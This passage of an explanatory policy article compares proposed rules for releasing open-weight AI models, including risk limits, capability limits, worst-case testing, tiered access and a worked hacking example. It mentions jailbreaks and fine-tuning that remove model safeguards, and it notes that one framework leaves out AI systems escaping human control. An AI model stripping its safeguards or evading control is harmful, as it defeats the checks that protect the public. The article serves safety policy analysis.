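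Only those the developer admits get the advantage. Baloo fears that limited access will widen the gap between well-funded organisations and everyone else, and many small software projects will never apply. Open-weight models already serve some of them well. Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 was slightly better than Anthropic's coding tool at spotting one common kind of flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see a record. GLM-5.2 cost about 17 cents per flaw found, roughly an eighth as much as the leading closed models. Attackers can run the same search at the same price, but a defender who finds a flaw once can repair it for everyone who installs the fix.

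The remaining answer is that most proposals would leave most open-weight models alone. Amodei would exempt the less capable models that start-ups and universities build, so a hospital could still run a small model on its own records and a researcher could study how one works inside. The exemption doesn't help people who need an open-weight model close to the frontier, as Hugging Face did in July. The proposal also still faces the enforcement argument. Amodei writes that testing would have to be global to be effective, which requires the Chinese government's cooperation. He thinks cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

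## Proposed alternatives to a moving baseline

A testing rule such as the one Amodei proposes needs a standard for deciding which models fail. Under a moving baseline, a model passes if it adds little to what people can already download. Critics have proposed other standards, as well as ways to give people some access to a failing model without publishing its weights.

### Reporting two comparisons

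Chen and Alaga recommend the smallest change, which is that developers state which baseline they use and report the added risk twice, once against the tools people had before capable AI models and once against the models already available. An uplift trial would then need a third group of participants, so a trial with 110 people in each group would need 330 people instead of 220.

Reporting each model's gain over a fixed baseline, such as a search engine, would answer the complaint that a phrase like "no meaningful uplift" leaves out which comparison the developer made. It would also reveal slow accumulation. If successive models each gain 2 points on the one before, the reported gain over a search engine would climb from 14 to 16 to 18 points. But no result triggers a restriction, so somebody must still decide how large a gain is too large. The fixed comparison also gets harder to run every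 year, because researchers have to recreate conditions in which people no longer work. For example, search engines now show AI-written answers, which the control group must not see.

### Limits on risk

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI discuss a limit on the risk itself, expressed as a combination of likelihood and severity. For example, a developer might be barred from a release that raises the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. If the estimated risk exceeds the limit, the developer adds safety measures and estimates the risk again before going ahead.

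Other industries have used fixed risk limits for decades. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries that use two limits like these require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

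A limit of this kind answers the ratchet objection if the assessor measures risk from a fixed point, because competitors' behaviour then doesn't change the measurement. It also settles in advance what counts as acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues describe how standard risk management sets its criteria in the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risk. A company that chooses its criteria afterwards can easily persuade itself that whatever it found is tolerable.

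For dangers that AI makes worse, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit marginal risk rather than total risk. They don't settle on a baseline, so their advice allows a limit on the increase since 2023 or since last month. Only the 2023 baseline would stop many small increases from adding up to a large one.

The main drawback of risk limits is that risk estimates are unreliable, partly because companies understand their models while governments have the intelligence on attackers. A company that must stay below a limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to divide an attack into steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and ask separate assessors about each. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk limits should for now inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

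Even with good estimates, people would have to agree on how much risk to accept. One survey of industrial rules found that the accepted yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

### Limits on capability

Because risk is hard to estimate, Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability limits, which define how capable a model can be before extra safeguards become necessary. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how people could use a model's abilities to cause harm, and set the limit at the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. After that, the assessor only has to test the model. Limits on the computing used in training are even easier to check, but they are such a poor guide to danger that Koessler and colleagues would use them only to pick out models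 for closer scrutiny.

The Berkeley researchers propose specific capability limits in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model exceeds the limit if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals. None of these sources is an AI model, so new model releases don't move the baseline.

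They want a wider margin of safety for open weights. They write that Anthropic draws its line for these weapons at the level of a human expert, and they suggest that a model whose weights a developer plans to publish should stay well below that, perhaps halfway to it. They would also leave safeguards out of the calculation for some limits, since users can remove them. Their proposal therefore addresses the objections about removable safeguards and irreversibility as well as the ratchet.

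The researchers try to avoid penalising careful measurement, so a small but detectable gain should lead to more testing and more work on safeguards, without by itself making the model intolerable. They suggest a lower threshold for weapons than for hacking, because physical defences take longer to build than software patches.

A capability limit can be too strict because harm depends on more than a model's abilities. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies setting such limits seem to focus mostly on whether a model could cause harm, and much less on how likely that is. A limit based on biology test scores, for example, might have blocked the models that gave novices little measurable help in the 2025 laboratory trial.

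### Testing the altered model

In worst-case testing, the developer attacks its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and the assessor measures the model after the attack. The developer still needs a limit to compare the result with. Tse and colleagues consider these tests necessary before open release and advise developers to start planning them before training begins. They cite evidence that the gap between what a model does with its safeguards and what it can do without them widens as models grow, so developers planning larger models should expect tests with the safeguards in place to miss more of what the models can do.

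They also sort potential users by what they can do to a model. Ordinary users rely on tools and jailbreaks that others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, professional teams can retrain it fully and build software around it, and a few actors have resources comparable to the developer's own. The groups can't be assessed separately, because ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has altered.

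Few small developers could afford testing on the scale of OpenAI's. The Berkeley researchers recommend a cheaper sequence, in which a developer starts with public benchmarks and pays experts for intensive testing only if the scores suggest the model is dangerous.

### Access in stages and tiers

Under the rules so far, a developer whose model fails has to keep the weights private. Özcan and colleagues want more options between fully open and private. Most models could stay fully open, and nobody would have to withdraw those already released. If a frontier model exceeded a defined safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could give the weights only to researchers whose credentials it had checked, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them its weights.

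Under this proposal, safety thresholds determine whether a release is restricted, regardless of how close the model is to the best closed models. Özcan and colleagues expect government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds, because international standards bodies work too slowly. They accept that some models may become too dangerous for any of the open tiers.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a preprint from the SAFE AI Foundation, put a similar idea into a formula:

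*B = max{X : R(C, A, D, K) ≤ R_max}*

Here X is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous download by anyone, and B is the widest access a regulator should allow. R is the expected risk once people are using the model. It depends on the model's capability (C), its autonomy (A), how serious the consequences are in the field where people use it (D), and the strength of the remaining controls (K), such as logging and the power to revoke access. Wider access weakens the controls, and at X = 1 the developer has none left. The regulator widens access until R reaches R_max, the maximum risk the regulator has chosen.

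The formula doesn't refer to other models, so a series of releases can't loosen the standard. But the assessor also has no way to record that a model merely duplicates one already available.

Toh and Jain propose sorting systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. They would place a system in the highest tier indicated by its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, or its purpose and safety record. A system whose safeguards turn out to be removable would get the narrowest access in its tier, or move up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. Since users can remove the safeguards of almost any open-weight model, a strict regulator could apply this clause even to the small teaching models the proposal is meant to keep open.

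Tiered access deals best with irreversibility, because a developer that still holds the weights can stop at any stage. But someone has to check identities, run the servers and watch for abuse. Toh and Jain concede that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that weights leak.

### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, combines most of these ideas and keeps marginal risk as one of its tools. Z.AI publishes some of the strongest open-weight models, so it has an interest in rules its own releases can satisfy. The framework covers only open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in dangerous fields, so it exempts most small developers.

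Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a release needs, with lighter duties for models well below the best closed ones. This baseline also moves, because the best closed models keep improving. A model as capable as GPT-5 would have been at the frontier in August 2025 and is well below it now. Its developer would face lighter duties today, although an attacker could do at least as much with it as before. Lighter duties make sense if defences have improved or if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Otherwise the developer is testing less only because other companies have built more capable models.

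A separate judgement about the risk that remains after safeguards determines whether the developer may publish:

| Zone | Finding | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have altered | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted users, or hosts the model while evaluating a weight release |
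| Red | The model crosses a red line for a particular danger, such as biological attack | Suspends the release |

The red lines come from a companion framework and don't depend on what rivals have published. Tse and colleagues adapt them to open weights by weighing four factors: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do once altered, and how much harm society can absorb. The model is over the threshold if the first three outweigh the fourth. A model too dangerous to publish this year could therefore be acceptable next year, after hospitals and software companies have strengthened their defences. The framework relies on an overall judgement, with no numbers or separate tests for the factors, so two honest assessors could reach different answers, and an outsider would struggle to show that either was wrong.

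The framework's rule on re-testing after material changes partly answers the objection that evidence becomes outdated. The rule covers the developer's changes but not the software that other people later build around a published model. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for new dangers from such software indirectly, for instance by tracking abuse of similar hosted models and altered copies on public sites.

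To keep small increases in risk from adding up, the framework advises developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends call for a different threshold, but it doesn't specify who should calculate the total across companies. It also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, so a critic mainly worried about AI systems escaping human control would need another rule.

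### One model under three rules

A hypothetical case shows how the rules can lead to different decisions. A developer wants to release a model that is slightly better at hacking than the best open-weight model available, and anyone can remove the new model's safeguards. An assessor lets unskilled testers use each model to attack 100 simulated company networks, then estimates how much small firms would lose to such attacks in a year.

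| Tools available to attackers | Networks broken into | Yearly losses |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2023 | 5 | $400 million |
| Best existing open-weight model, safeguards removed | 38 | $780 million |
| New model, safeguards removed | 41 | $810 million |

With its refusals intact, the new model helps testers break into only 6 networks, compared with 80 for a professional without a model, and losses would stay at $780 million.

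The moving rule lets the developer publish if the release adds no more than $50 million a year to current losses. The fixed rule allows publication if losses are no more than $400 million above their 2023 level, or $800 million in total. The capability limit is 40 networks, which is half the professional's score. The Berkeley researchers suggest the same margin for weapons.

| Circumstances | Moving rule | Fixed rule | Capability limit |
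|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers leave the safeguards in place | publish | publish | publish |
| Attackers remove the safeguards | publish | withhold | withhold |
| They remove them, but better defences have cut losses by $100 million | publish | publish | withhold |
| They remove them, and a foreign developer has already published an equal model | publish | withhold | withhold |

If the assessor tests only the model as released, all three rules let it through.

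Once the safeguards are gone, the new model adds $30 million a year. That is within the moving limit, but it exceeds the $20 million that earlier releases have left under the fixed rule. The model is also one network over the capability limit.

Better defences lower losses to $710 million even with the new model out, so the fixed rule permits the release. The capability verdict stays the same because the simulated networks haven't changed. An assessor who updated the networks to match the new defences might get a lower score and reach a different verdict.

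If an equal foreign model is already available, losses are $810 million whether or not the developer releases its own. The moving-baseline rule permits the release because it adds no losses. The other two rules still forbid it, although withholding the model protects nobody if the foreign one really is a perfect substitute.

Staged access could change whether the fixed rule allows publication. Suppose the developer first gives the model to vetted security firms, and the flaws they repair reduce yearly losses by $20 million. Total yearly losses after publication would then be $790 million, and the rule would allow the developer to publish. The capability limit would still block publication unless whoever set it agreed that stronger defences justified raising it.

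### Objections to the alternatives

The case makes measurement look easier than it is. With 100 networks, a score of 41 has a 95% confidence interval from about 31 to 51, so the assessor can't tell whether the new model differs from the old one, or be sure that either is below the limit. If the assessor cautiously compares the upper end of the interval with the limit, the older model should have stayed private too.

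Estimates of losses are even less reliable, and errors in them matter more under the fixed rule. If the assessor underestimates losses by a tenth, both with and without the new model, but knows the 2023 figure from records, the total after release appears to be $729 million and the model passes under the fixed rule. The moving rule gives the same answer as before, since the estimated addition only falls from $30 million to $27 million. This is an advantage of comparing a model with its immediate predecessors. Experts can also interpret similar evidence differently. Özcan and colleagues describe two reports on AI and biology, from RAND and the US National Academies, which agreed that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise but differed greatly on how urgent the danger was.

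A fixed limit can also forbid a release that changes nothing, as in the example of the foreign model. Exempting models that are no better or easier to use than one already available would remove much of this problem. Because the exemption allows no increase, it would not let risk rise again through small steps. But a reckless developer could still raise the level that others may match, and a company would be tempted to call an improved model a duplicate. The exemption would also not account for accidents among new users.

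A limit in one country may just move the release to another. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as a potential weapons risk and kept it closed, while DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks in July 2025. They caution that the benchmarks didn't measure the dangers Anthropic was worried about. Toh and Jain accept that some developers will publish regardless, and claim only that tiers would make the spread of frontier models costlier and less frequent. In the invented case, if an equal foreign model arrived after six months, withholding the model would prevent about $15 million of losses.

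The country that sets the limit may also not be the one that suffers, since people in both can download the same weights. The Berkeley researchers note that infrastructure damage a rich country could withstand might be catastrophic elsewhere.

The hardest question for a fixed rule is who is responsible for the combined harm. In the hypothetical case, earlier releases had already raised yearly losses by $380 million, but the developer that would add $30 million is refused. Dividing the allowance equally would be fairer, but it would reserve shares for companies that may never use them and leave none for newcomers.

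Regulators have limited total risk before. US rules for rocket launches used to set separate risk limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. But the launch company controls all three dangers, so a regulator can hold it to the total.

No AI developer has that position, and the proposals differ on who should fill it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate source of risk limits, but warn that checking companies' estimates would take a lot of effort and expertise. The Berkeley researchers cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts, depending on the risk, wanted third parties to set the thresholds. Toh and Jain propose national safety institutes, coordinated by a body like the one that writes the internet's technical standards. A government could keep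 a running total for the models its own companies publish, but it would have to estimate what foreign models add and could not block their release.
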